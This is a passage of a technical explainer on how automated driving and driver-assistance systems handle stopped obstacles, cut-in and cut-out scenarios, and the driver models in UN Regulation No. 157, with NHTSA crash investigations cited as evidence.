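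A system can reduce the conflict by braking gently at first, as it can with a possible cut-in. Suppose it has an uncertain detection at 200 m and brakes at 2 m/s² while it checks for another 1.5 seconds. It then needs to brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop in time, compared with 4.5 m/s² if it had kept its speed during the check. If the object turns out to be a bridge, the car has slowed by 11 km/h. That would be a nuisance if it happened often, but it is much less dangerous than an unexpected emergency stop.

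Needless braking can also cause harm. In December 2024 and January 2025, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened two engineering analyses of emergency braking without cause. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 44 owner reports for one, and NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 106 for the other. These reports do not establish how often the fault occurs, but they show why manufacturers worry about it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so the crashes show the danger of a car standing still in traffic but are not evidence that a false detection stopped them.

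The right threshold depends on who is responsible for the obstacles the system misses. The designer of a driver assistance system can accept more misses and rely on the driver to brake. An ADS has no supervising driver, so if it cannot distinguish a stopped car from a bridge at 150 m, it should not travel at 130 km/h, however few false alarms it produces.

The United Nations track tests check for needless braking only when it is severe. The vehicle must not start an emergency manoeuvre with a braking demand above 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Testers run this test with no vehicle ahead, with a car ahead and with a motorcycle ahead. A system that brakes at 4 m/s² for every manhole lid could pass, although the regulation's general requirement for stable driving would count against it.

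### How the target and the road change the task

At a minimum, the regulation requires tests with a stopped car, a stopped motorcycle, a standing pedestrian and a target that represents a blocked lane. It also requires tests with a target only partly in the lane, with several obstacles in a row and on a curved road. The approval authority selects the parameters for each test.

Smaller targets are harder because the sensors receive less information while the stopping distance stays the same. With the camera in the earlier example, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide covers 20 pixels across only at about 42 m, which is enough distance to stop from about 70 km/h when braking at 6 m/s². The pedestrian's height and other sensors help, but people reflect radar less strongly than cars do. The regulation's range test uses a motorcycle and a pedestrian, in the ego vehicle's lane and at the outer edges of the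 neighbouring lanes, so manufacturers cannot establish the detection range with an easy target such as a lorry.

When an object blocks only part of the lane, the system must measure its sideways position accurately. An ego vehicle 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m free on each side. If a stopped vehicle sticks out 0.5 m into the lane, the ego vehicle could pass with 0.3 m to spare. At a distance of 150 m, that gap spans about a tenth of a degree, so the system may have to slow down before it can measure the gap accurately enough. The regulation allows the vehicle to steer partly into the next lane only if an ordinary lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk to anyone.

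On a curve, the system must estimate where its lane goes before it can determine whether an object is in it. If the curve has a radius of 1,000 m, the lane 150 m ahead lies about 11 m, or roughly three lane widths, to the side of the vehicle's straight-ahead direction. An object straight ahead may therefore be a sign beside the road, while a stopped car in the lane appears well to one side. A 10 per cent error in the estimated curvature misplaces the lane by about 1.1 m at that distance, which is enough for the system to misjudge whether a vehicle near the lane marking is in the lane.

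Several obstacles in a row test whether the system can tell them apart and stop for the nearest one. The regulation's example is a motorcycle standing behind a car, so that the ego vehicle reaches the motorcycle first. The car produces a stronger radar echo and a larger image. If the software merges the two into one object at the car's position, it may plan to stop where the motorcycle is standing.

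Darkness mainly affects cameras, since radar and lidar send out their own signals. Dipped headlights usually light less than 100 m of road, so beyond that distance a camera may depend on tail lights, reflectors or street lighting. Ford's manual warned of limited detection of vehicles without tail lights at night. The United Nations list of stationary tests includes no separate run in the dark. The regulation instead requires the manufacturer to show the authority, during an audit, that the system controls the vehicle safely in conditions the track tests did not cover.

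A system also has to recognise when its visibility has worsened, or it will not slow down. In March 2026 the American agency NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name, to an engineering analysis of crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well the cars detect such conditions and warn the driver. The investigation covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CBT News. In some of the crashes, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time.

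### Crashes with driver assistance systems

American investigations have found many crashes in which neither the assistance system nor the supervising driver responded in time to an obstacle in plain view. The best-known investigation, into Tesla's Autopilot, began in August 2021 after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. The first crash on the investigating agency's list happened in January 2018, when a Tesla hit a parked fire engine near Los Angeles (Fortune, 2021). By June 2022 the count had reached 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, with 15 injuries and one death (Fortune, 2022).

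In most of these crashes, the driver could have seen the scene an average of about 8 seconds before impact. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Upgrades Tesla Investigation Into Emergency Vehicle Crashes* (2022) quotes the agency's finding that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 m in a second, and braking at 6 m/s² for that full second would slow it by only 22 km/h.

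The agency later widened its review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The 211 include crashes into moving targets, such as a lorry turning across the road, so the figure is not a count of crashes into stationary ones.

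The agency had enough data for 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Crash data leave out drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so this is not the general failure rate of human supervision. But it does show that relying on the driver to handle obstacles the system misses can fail even when there is plenty of time.

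Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 after concluding that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation because of the recall and opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was effective. The recall addressed driver attention and did not require the cars to detect stopped vehicles from further away.

Two fatal crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es show the sensor limitation more directly. Both cars hit stopped vehicles in early 2024 with BlueCruise engaged, and three people died in total. In San Antonio, the car was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) on a straight, lit motorway with a clear view of about 1,300 feet (400 m). Braking at about 1.5 m/s² from that distance would have stopped the car in time. Neither the system nor the driver braked, and the driver looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds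 before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation, and that the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed to the crash.

The second crash took place at night on a curve through road works in Philadelphia. The driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 71 mph (114 km/h) in a 45 mph zone. The road layout allowed a view of at least 160 m, but the system registered the stopped car as the vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact. Another car had just swerved out of the lane, and the investigators could not determine how long it had blocked the view. Both Fords were travelling above the speed above which cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. At the posted limit, the car in Philadelphia would have been below that speed.

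A separate investigation of BlueCruise by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, covers about 129,000 cars and lists four crashes, including these two. NHTSA also noted a pattern of near misses in owners' reports, in which cruise control did not slow for stopped or slow vehicles and the driver had to brake hard. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025 and was still seeking data from Ford that June (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

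A newer case concerns openpilot, driver assistance software that owners add to their cars with a device from comma.ai. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026. It covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles that killed three people and injured 11. One of the fatal crashes was into a stopped emergency vehicle in Louisiana. The agency's early review suggests that the software may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead, but a preliminary evaluation is not a finding of a defect.

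These counts do not show which system is safest, because the investigations differ in how many vehicles, what distances and which types of crash they cover, and companies learn of crashes in different ways. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mainly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, while most of the other manufacturers it asked relied on customers' claims.

A fatal crash in China showed that a system can detect an obstacle too late to prevent a collision. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance hit a concrete barrier at road works on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi's released data, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, within a few seconds of the warning. Stopping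 from 116 km/h at 6 m/s² with a half-second delay takes about 103 m and nearly 6 seconds, which is more time than the system or a driver responding to its warning had.

### Crashes with automated driving systems

An ADS can also fail to respond to a stopped vehicle, but a driver's misplaced trust in an assistance system cannot explain such a crash. In May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 200 cars using an ADS from Avride. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos show some of the cars failing to slow or stop for stopped or slow vehicles, and others hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

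The 16 crashes also include faulty lane changes and failures to avoid vehicles that entered the lane, and the agency does not say how many were of each type. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat each time, but the ADS was driving. The crashes happened in two cities, so they are weak evidence about detection at 150 m on a motorway. They do show that an ADS can fail to avoid a stationary object even when the car needs less distance to stop than it would on a motorway.

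## What does a cut-out test?

A cut-out tests whether a system can stop for something that the vehicle ahead has just revealed. The system must brake as it would for a stationary target, but it starts later and with less road. The road available depends mainly on the system's following distance before the cut-out. The test therefore measures both how quickly the system reacts and how cautious it is about what it cannot see.

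### From the hidden obstacle to the stop

While the lead vehicle hides the obstacle, the system can usefully decide only how far back to stay. When the lead vehicle starts to leave the lane, its first movement looks like ordinary drifting, as in a cut-in, and the driver models in the United Nations regulation again do not react to the first 0.375 m of this movement.

The obstacle comes into view one edge at a time. Suppose the ego and lead vehicles travel at 120 km/h with a time headway of 2 seconds. When the lead vehicle is 70 m from a stopped car, it starts to move sideways at 1.5 m/s. All three vehicles are 1.9 m wide and 4.5 m long, and they start in the middle of a straight lane. The view from the middle of the ego vehicle's front changes as follows.

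| What is visible of the stopped car | Time since the lead vehicle began to move | Distance to the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| First edge | 0.3 s | 131 m |
| Half | 0.6 s | 120 m |
| All of it | 1.1 s | 106 m |

The regulation's first driver model, performance model 1, needs about 121 m to stop from this speed. A system with the same delay and brakes stops in time if it responds to the first visible edge of the stopped car, but hits the car at about 55 km/h if it responds only once the whole car is in view. Software that can recognise a car from a strip of bodywork therefore has a large advantage. Conventional radar is at a disadvantage because it has never tracked the stopped car in motion.

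Narrow obstacles come into view later than wide ones. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide in the middle of the lane would appear about 0.2 seconds after the edge of a car, when the ego vehicle has travelled another 8 m. If a motorcycle is standing behind a stopped car, the edge of the car appears first even though the motorcycle is nearer. The regulation's track tests include a single car, a single motorcycle, this combination of the two, a standing pedestrian and a blocked lane.

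Once the lead vehicle has left the lane, the system has to brake or steer. At 120 km/h, moving 2 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 38 m, while braking takes 83 m after the same delay. At 60 km/h the difference is only about 4 m. But steering needs a free lane, and the lead vehicle has just moved into an adjacent one. The regulation allows an evasive lane crossing only if the vehicle has front, side and rear sensors that can assess the danger of crossing.

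### Accelerating into the gap

A speed-control system keeps its distance from a lead vehicle if there is one, and otherwise drives at the speed the driver or the software has set. When the lead vehicle leaves, the system normally accelerates toward that speed. In the simulation by Bi and colleagues, Apollo accelerated at about 1 m/s² after the vehicle ahead had changed lanes. Nothing was hidden in front of that vehicle, so accelerating was the right response.

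The same response is harmful if a stopped car is ahead. At 60 km/h, accelerating at 1 m/s² during the 1.15-second delay in performance model 1 adds 3.6 m to the stopping distance, so a vehicle that would otherwise have stopped just short of the stopped car hits it at about 27 km/h.

This happened in the January 2018 crash near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine. According to the NTSB, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to go round the fire engine, while the Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit it at about 31 mph (50 km/h). Consumer Reports adds that the Tesla was accelerating from 21 mph (34 km/h) towards a set speed of 80 mph (129 km/h). Autopilot detected the fire engine 0.49 seconds before impact, when it was less than 7 m away. The driver told investigators that he did not see the fire engine until after the crash.

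A system can reduce this risk by holding its speed until it confirms that the road ahead is clear. Waiting one second before accelerating at 1 m/s² leaves the car less than 4 km/h slower than if it had accelerated immediately.

Dropping the lead vehicle as a target too early is also a problem, because its rear corner may still be in the lane and its driver may brake or swerve back. For about a second, the system has to track both the departing vehicle and the obstacle, and respond to whichever requires harder braking.

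### What makes a cut-out easy or hard

The regulation's guidance defines the starting conditions below.

| Parameter | Definition | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed (Ve0) | Speed at the start | A higher speed lengthens the stopping distance |
| Gap (dx0) | Distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the lead vehicle | A longer gap leaves more room to stop |
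| Lateral speed (Vy) | Sideways speed of the lead vehicle | A higher speed exposes the obstacle sooner, but lets the lead vehicle leave later |
| Lead vehicle's width (doy) | Width of the lead vehicle | A wider vehicle hides the obstacle for longer |
| Lead vehicle's length (dox) | Length of the lead vehicle | A longer vehicle puts the obstacle further from the ego vehicle |
| Distance to the obstacle (dx0_f) | Distance from the front of the lead vehicle to the rear of the obstacle | A shorter distance leaves less room to stop |
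| Obstacle's speed (Vf0) | Speed at the start | A moving obstacle lowers the closing speed |

In the example at 120 km/h, replacing the lead car with a lorry 2.5 m wide delays the first view of the obstacle from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A long lorry partly makes up for this, because an extra 12 m of length puts the ego vehicle 12 m further from the obstacle.

The dangerous cut-outs are those that reveal a stopped or nearly stopped vehicle. At 120 km/h with a 2-second headway, performance model 1 can avoid any vehicle moving steadily at 35 km/h or more, even if the lead vehicle leaves the lane at the last moment.

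Most cut-outs do not reveal a slower vehicle. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found 3,069 cut-outs in drone recordings of German motorways, of which only 819 had a vehicle further ahead that was slower than the ego vehicle. They simulated these 819 cases as recorded and in several simplified forms. For two of the four driver models, the form that assumed constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change missed nearly all the failures that occurred with the recorded movements. For the other two, the only simplified forms that came close to the results with recorded movements included the acceleration or braking of both vehicles ahead. A test that fixes only the starting values in the table can therefore misjudge how hard a real cut-out was.

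### Why the following distance decides the outcome

In performance model 1, the delay starts when the lead vehicle's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. Risk evaluation takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the vehicle begins to slow. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

| | 60 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the 1.15 s delay | 19.2 m | 38.3 m |
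| Distance while braking builds up | 9.5 m | 19.5 m |
| Distance under full braking | 13.6 m | 63.5 m |
| Stopping distance | 42 m | 121 m |

The road available consists of the gap, the length of the lead vehicle and the distance from the lead vehicle to the obstacle. The ego vehicle avoids a stopped obstacle if

dx0_f > stopping distance − THW × v − dox

where all the distances apply at the moment the delay starts. With a headway of 2 seconds, the gap is 33 m at 60 km/h and 67 m at 120 km/h. If the lead car is 4.5 m long, it has to begin leaving about 5 m before the obstacle at 60 km/h, but about 50 m before it at 120 km/h. Doubling the speed doubles the gap but nearly triples the stopping distance.

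Shorter headways require the lead vehicle to leave earlier:

| Headway | Minimum distance to obstacle at 60 km/h | Minimum distance to obstacle at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 m | 50 m |
| 1.6 s | 11 m | 64 m |
| 1 s | 21 m | 84 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 100 m |

The lead vehicle also has to avoid the obstacle, which limits how late it can change lanes. Once it is 0.375 m off centre, it has to move about 1.5 m further sideways to clear a car of the same width. At a lateral speed of 1.5 m/s, this takes about a second, in which the vehicle travels 17 m at 60 km/h or 34 m at 120 km/h.

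At 60 km/h, a lead car that gets past the obstacle has left the lane at least 17 m before reaching it, far more than the 5 m that the car behind needs. This explains the regulation's statement that a 2-second headway is enough to avoid every stopped vehicle exposed by a cut-out. The accompanying worked sheets cover speeds up to 60 km/h.

At 120 km/h the statement no longer holds for this example. If the lead car swerves out between 34 and 50 m before the obstacle, it avoids a collision, but the car following 2 seconds behind hits the obstacle at up to about 57 km/h. A headway of 2 seconds is enough up to about 95 km/h if the lead car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, but only up to about 70 km/h if it swerves at 3 m/s. A separate annex of the regulation has charts that sort the starting conditions for cut-outs at 80 to 130 km/h into avoidable, difficult and unavoidable.

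The regulation does not require a 2-second headway either. Its minimum for a passenger car at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, and national rules apply above that speed. To cover the example at 120 km/h, a system would need a headway of about 2.5 seconds, or 83 m. Other drivers are more likely to cut into a gap that long, so a manufacturer has to weigh the cut-out scenario against the cut-in scenario.

Published tests can come close to these limits. Humanetics' *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), a supplier's overview of the European safety rating's tests, lists cut-outs at a TTC of 3 seconds, with the test car approaching a stationary target at 70 or 90 km/h. If the 3 seconds apply to the test car, it has 75 m at 90 km/h, slightly less than the 77 m that performance model 1 needs.

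Simulations confirm that headway matters. For *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Kristiansson (2022) simulated 5,100 cut-outs at 20 to 60 km/h with a version of performance model 1. The headway ranged from 0.2 to 2 seconds, and the lead vehicle began to cut out 6 to 40 m from a stationary vehicle. Excluding runs in which the lead vehicle hit the stationary vehicle, there was only one collision, at 60 km/h with a headway of 0.2 seconds. With a headway of 0.6 seconds, the TTC never fell below 1.2 seconds.

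This nearly perfect result depends partly on a braking rule added to the model. In Kristiansson's version, the car braked at 0.85 g, with no delay or build-up, as soon as the TTC fell below 2 seconds. Braking like this stops a car from 60 km/h in 17 m. With the delay and braking in the worked example, a car following 1 second behind would still hit the obstacle if the lead car left the lane between 17 and 21 m before it.

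Of the four distances that Kristiansson compared in detail, the hardest was 15 m, where the lowest TTC was 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds at 6 m, the shortest distance. At 6 m, a fast lead vehicle could not steer clear in time, so only the slower runs remained.

De Gelder and Op den Camp used headways from 2 down to 0.2 seconds for each of their 819 recorded cases, because the original gaps would have produced no collisions. They ran each model 8,190 times, and the results depended strongly on when the model began to respond.

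| What makes the driver model brake | Collisions | Runs with a TTC of 1 s or less |
|---|---|---|
| TTC below the limit in the regulation's cut-in rule | 195 | 4,623 |
| TTC below 2 s | 65 | 1,219 |
| Unsafe distance, lengthwise and sideways | 21 | 94 |
| Unsafe distance, with gentle braking | 23 | 91 |

The two models that respond to an unsafe distance did far better than the two that wait for a low TTC, even though de Gelder and Op den Camp describe one of the better two as braking only gently. Most of the benefit evidently comes from acting early. However, these runs came from ordinary traffic in which the exposed vehicle was slower but still moving, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would stop from 120 km/h for a stationary car.

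A system can also treat the hidden road as a possible danger before it has any evidence of an obstacle. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) reports a test of this idea at a simulated junction. A planner that tracked the areas hidden from view braked before a hidden vehicle appeared, while a planner that did not track them kept its speed and avoided the vehicle by only 0.2 m.

Such caution adds travel time, and how much depends on what the system assumes might be hidden. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), a simulated vehicle had to pass three parked motorhomes in a narrow street with 0.325 m to spare. Under the study's example assumptions about hidden road users, it slowed to below walking speed at each motorhome. On a motorway, the equivalent precaution is to keep a longer headway, especially behind a lorry, but other vehicles then cut in more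 often.

### What could give earlier warning?

A real system might detect something before the lead vehicle has moved 0.375 m, the threshold in the regulation's driver models. At 120 km/h, each extra second of warning gives the following car another 33 m to stop, about twice the 16 m it lacked in the worst case above. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that its human-driver models cannot.

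The simplest early cue is a view past the lead vehicle. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a stopped car 121 m ahead is fully visible beside a lead car 67 m ahead if no barrier or vegetation blocks the view across the bend. The system then faces a stationary target in plain view rather than a cut-out. On a straight road, a camera behind the windscreen may see through the windows of a car ahead, but not through a van or lorry. Radar signals can pass under the lead vehicle and back, although the echo is weaker. Tests can make such views harder to get. The cut-out test in Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2026) uses a "Large Obstruction Vehicle" as the lead vehicle instead of a robot-controlled platform.

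The lead vehicle's movements can also give a warning. If it brakes before it swerves, the ego vehicle will already be slowing when the obstacle appears. If the ego vehicle has slowed from 120 to 109 km/h by then, it needs 17 m less to stop, which is enough to prevent the collision in the worst case above. If the lead driver swerves without braking, the high sideways speed suggests this may not be an ordinary lane change. Braking hard on that evidence alone would be a mistake, since most cut-outs don't reveal anything slower ahead. As with a possible cut-in, the system could ease off the power first and brake harder once it sees an obstacle.

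Sensors can often detect traffic further ahead in neighbouring lanes than in the ego vehicle's own lane, where the lead vehicle blocks the view. Several vehicles leaving the same lane one after another suggest that it is blocked, as does traffic slowing beside a lane that appears free. Flashing lights are a stronger sign. In the crash near Los Angeles, the fire engine and a police vehicle both had their emergency lights on, so a system able to recognise them might have used them as a cue not to accelerate.

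Vehicle-to-vehicle messages do not depend on a line of sight. If a stopped car broadcasts its position and the ego vehicle, travelling at 120 km/h, receives the message 300 m away, the system has 9 seconds to respond. But the stopped car, or another vehicle that has detected it, needs a working transmitter, and a pedestrian or a fallen load normally has none. The position also has to be accurate to within a lane. An error of 3.5 m could make a car on the hard shoulder appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane, or the reverse. A system that is unsure of the position can still slow down gently to increase its headway before the lead vehicle moves out of the lane.

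## Which of these collisions should a system be expected to avoid?

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a system should avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided in the same situation. To apply this standard, an approval authority has to decide whether such a driver could have avoided a collision after a cut-in with a particular gap and speed. The regulation includes two simulated drivers for this purpose, but they give different results in many cases. Comparisons with real drivers suggest that one brakes too late and the other too readily.

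### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations regulation sorts critical scenarios by simulating how a driver would respond. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the scenario is preventable and the system has to avoid the collision too. In unpreventable scenarios, where the simulated driver crashes, the system generally only has to reduce the risk.

The simulated driver never controls the real car. A manufacturer may use any control strategy that does at least as well.

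*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with three others. First, a regulator could set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, but a manufacturer could hardly prove in advance that its system meets it. Human drivers have about one fatal crash in 3.4 million hours, so 100 test cars driving day and night would need about 225 years to show that they were safer, and a software change could mean starting again. Second, a regulator could average a system's results over a fixed set of scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. Third, it could prescribe how the system must drive, for example by fixing its headway.

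Regulation No. 157 mainly specifies the situations that a system must handle. Manufacturers therefore know what to design for, and authorities can check the result fairly easily. But one can't tell from such a rule how many crashes it will prevent, and its value depends on which situations the regulator includes.

The regulation does not specify how much better than average a "competent and careful" driver is, so in practice the models' parameters define the standard. It is higher than average driving because the simulated driver is always attentive, unlike some real drivers. But both simulated drivers can only brake, which lowers the standard in another respect: a cut-in that a skilled driver could avoid by steering but not by braking counts as unpreventable.

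### Performance model 1

Performance model 1 represents a driver who does nothing until there is an emergency and then brakes hard. For a cut-in, the United Nations regulation gives these values:

| Step | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering zone | 0.375 m from the lane centre | Sideways movement that the driver ignores |
| Risk perception | 0.4 s | Time to recognise a lane change once the other car leaves the zone |
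| Danger threshold | TTC of 2 s | The driver does not brake if the TTC is longer |
| Delay | 0.75 s | Time from recognising the danger to the start of braking |
| Braking | 0.774 g, reached in 0.6 s | Deceleration rises steadily to 7.6 m/s² and stays there |

Full braking therefore begins 1.75 seconds after the other car leaves the wandering zone. This delay is the same however abruptly the other car moves. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the car moves 0.9 m in that time, and at 1.8 m/s it moves more than 3 m, almost a full lane width.

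The cut-out version uses the same times and the 2-second headway threshold mentioned earlier. For lead-vehicle deceleration, the 0.4 seconds start when the lead vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s².

The regulation does not explain where these numbers come from. The Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA, gives some of the background in its safety framework, and Mattas and colleagues report that the model's developers based their estimates on extensive observation of drivers.

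### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The regulation's performance model 2 is the Fuzzy Safety Model, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Fuzzy logic allows a situation to be partly dangerous instead of only safe or dangerous, so the simulated driver can brake gently for a mild risk and harder for a serious one. The model repeats three steps throughout the manoeuvre.

It begins with a lateral check, which asks whether the two cars' paths will cross. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle's lane, and the following condition must hold:

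dy / Vy < (d + combined length of both vehicles) / (v − u) + 0.1 s

This condition reverses the earlier one for getting past a car that moves across slowly, and adds a safety margin of 0.1 seconds. As before, dy is the sideways distance, Vy is the other car's sideways speed, d is the gap, and v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other car. The model does not brake if the ego vehicle would get past in time.

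The second step calculates two risk scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score (PFS) assumes that the other car might brake at 7 m/s² at any moment. It compares the gap with two distances:

comfortable distance = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 4 m/s²) − u² / (2 × 7 m/s²) + 2 m

emergency distance = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) − u² / (2 × 7 m/s²)

PFS = (comfortable distance − (d − 2 m)) / (comfortable distance − emergency distance)

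The first two terms give the ego vehicle's stopping distance, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at either a comfortable 4 m/s² or a maximum of 6 m/s². The third is the other car's braking distance, which gives the ego vehicle more room to stop. The model sets the score to 0 if the formula gives a negative result and to 1 if it gives more than 1.

The critical score (CFS) assumes, like the regulation's cut-in formula, that the other car keeps its speed:

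comfortable distance = x + w² / (2 × 4 m/s²)

emergency distance = x + w² / (2 × 6 m/s²)

CFS = (comfortable distance − d) / (comfortable distance − emergency distance)

Here w is the closing speed expected after the reaction time, and x is the distance the gap shrinks during that time. If the ego vehicle is not yet braking, w is the present closing speed. If it is already braking hard enough to eliminate the closing speed within 0.75 seconds, the model uses the distance needed to do so at that braking rate.

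When a vehicle at 120 km/h follows a car at 80 km/h, the proactive score rises above 0 once the gap falls below about 133 m and reaches 1 at 84 m. The critical score rises above 0 only at 24 m and reaches 1 at 19 m. Because the proactive score rises so much earlier, the model anticipates danger well, but it can also brake for cars that are still far away.

Finally, the model turns the scores into braking:

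braking = PFS × 4 m/s², if CFS is 0

braking = 4 m/s² + CFS × 2 m/s², if CFS is above 0

The deceleration begins after 0.75 seconds and rises at the same rate as in performance model 1.

For a cut-out, the Fuzzy Safety Model skips the lateral check, because the obstacle is already in the lane, and calculates the scores for the obstacle. The reaction time cannot start until the lead vehicle's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. From 120 km/h, the simulated driver then needs about 125 m to stop, compared with 121 m in performance model 1. The distances are similar because the driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model reacts 0.4 seconds sooner but brakes less hard.

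### One cut-in under both models

The models differ much more for cut-ins. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 120 km/h and a car in the next lane travels at 80 km/h, 27 m ahead. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.9 m wide. The other car starts from the middle of its lane and moves sideways into the ego vehicle's lane at a steady 1 m/s. The calculation for the Fuzzy Safety Model treats the 0.75 seconds as a single delay before braking begins.

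| | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger | After 0.78 s | Immediately |
| Starts to brake | After 1.53 s | After 0.75 s |
| Gap when braking starts | 10.1 m | 18.7 m |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Outcome | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 16 km/h | Closest gap of 1.5 m |

The Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the collision with little more than half the braking because it starts to brake about 0.8 seconds earlier. Performance model 1 would need a starting gap of at least 28.3 m to avoid the collision.

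Performance model 1, the regulation's simulated human driver, cannot prevent this collision. The regulation's separate cut-in formula still requires an automated system to avoid it, because the gap is 14.8 m when the other car's tyre reaches the measuring line, just above the formula's limit of 14.2 m. This is one of the cases in which the regulation requires more of an automated system than of the simulated driver.

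### "Difficult" and "unavoidable" tests

Approval authorities also need to know how hard a preventable scenario is, because a system could pass any number of easy tests. The United Nations regulation requires them to include track tests in a "difficult" range and in an "unavoidable collision" range, where these exist. It suggests the following limits, which depend on the model:

| | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model, cut-in | Fuzzy Safety Model, cut-out |
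|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or avoidable | Braking below 5 m/s² is enough | PFS of 0.85 or less | PFS of 0 |
| Medium | No such class | PFS above 0.85, CFS below 0.9 | PFS above 0, CFS below 0.5 |
| Difficult | Braking below 5 m/s² is not enough | CFS of 0.9 or more | CFS of 0.5 or more |
| Unavoidable | Braking at 7.6 m/s² is not enough | The simulated driver collides | The simulated driver collides |

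The cut-in in the worked example is unavoidable under performance model 1. It is difficult under the Fuzzy Safety Model because the critical score reaches 0.99 before braking starts.

Cut-outs have their own limits because a stationary obstacle makes the two scores almost equal. Mattas and colleagues found that the critical score then rises before the driver can respond, so nearly every case would count as difficult. They therefore use the scores at the moment the lead vehicle leaves the wandering zone. At 120 km/h, a stopped car is an easy case if it is at least 168 m away at that moment, a difficult one at 141 m or less, and an unavoidable collision below about 125 m. For lead-vehicle deceleration with a 2-second headway, performance model 1 produces no difficult or unavoidable cases.

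The Joint Research Centre has tested the cut-in classes with real vehicles. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a track campaign in which another vehicle changed lanes ahead of the test vehicle. They concluded that testers can perform the required manoeuvres and that the Fuzzy Safety Model is effective at sorting preventable cut-ins by difficulty. They also suggest using the model to plan and analyse cut-in tests beyond Regulation No. 157, since a good ranking would let authorities cover varied traffic with few runs.

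The team included several of the model's developers, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence. A correct ranking is also weaker evidence than a correct boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, because a model can rank ten cut-ins correctly by difficulty and still be wrong about which collisions a careful human could avoid.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets distances that an automated vehicle must keep so that it cannot cause a crash, instead of starting from human behaviour. In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Olleja (2026) describes the reasoning behind RSS that there would be no crashes if every vehicle followed the rules.

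The minimum distance to a vehicle ahead is

d_min = v × ρ + a × ρ² / 2 + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × b_front)

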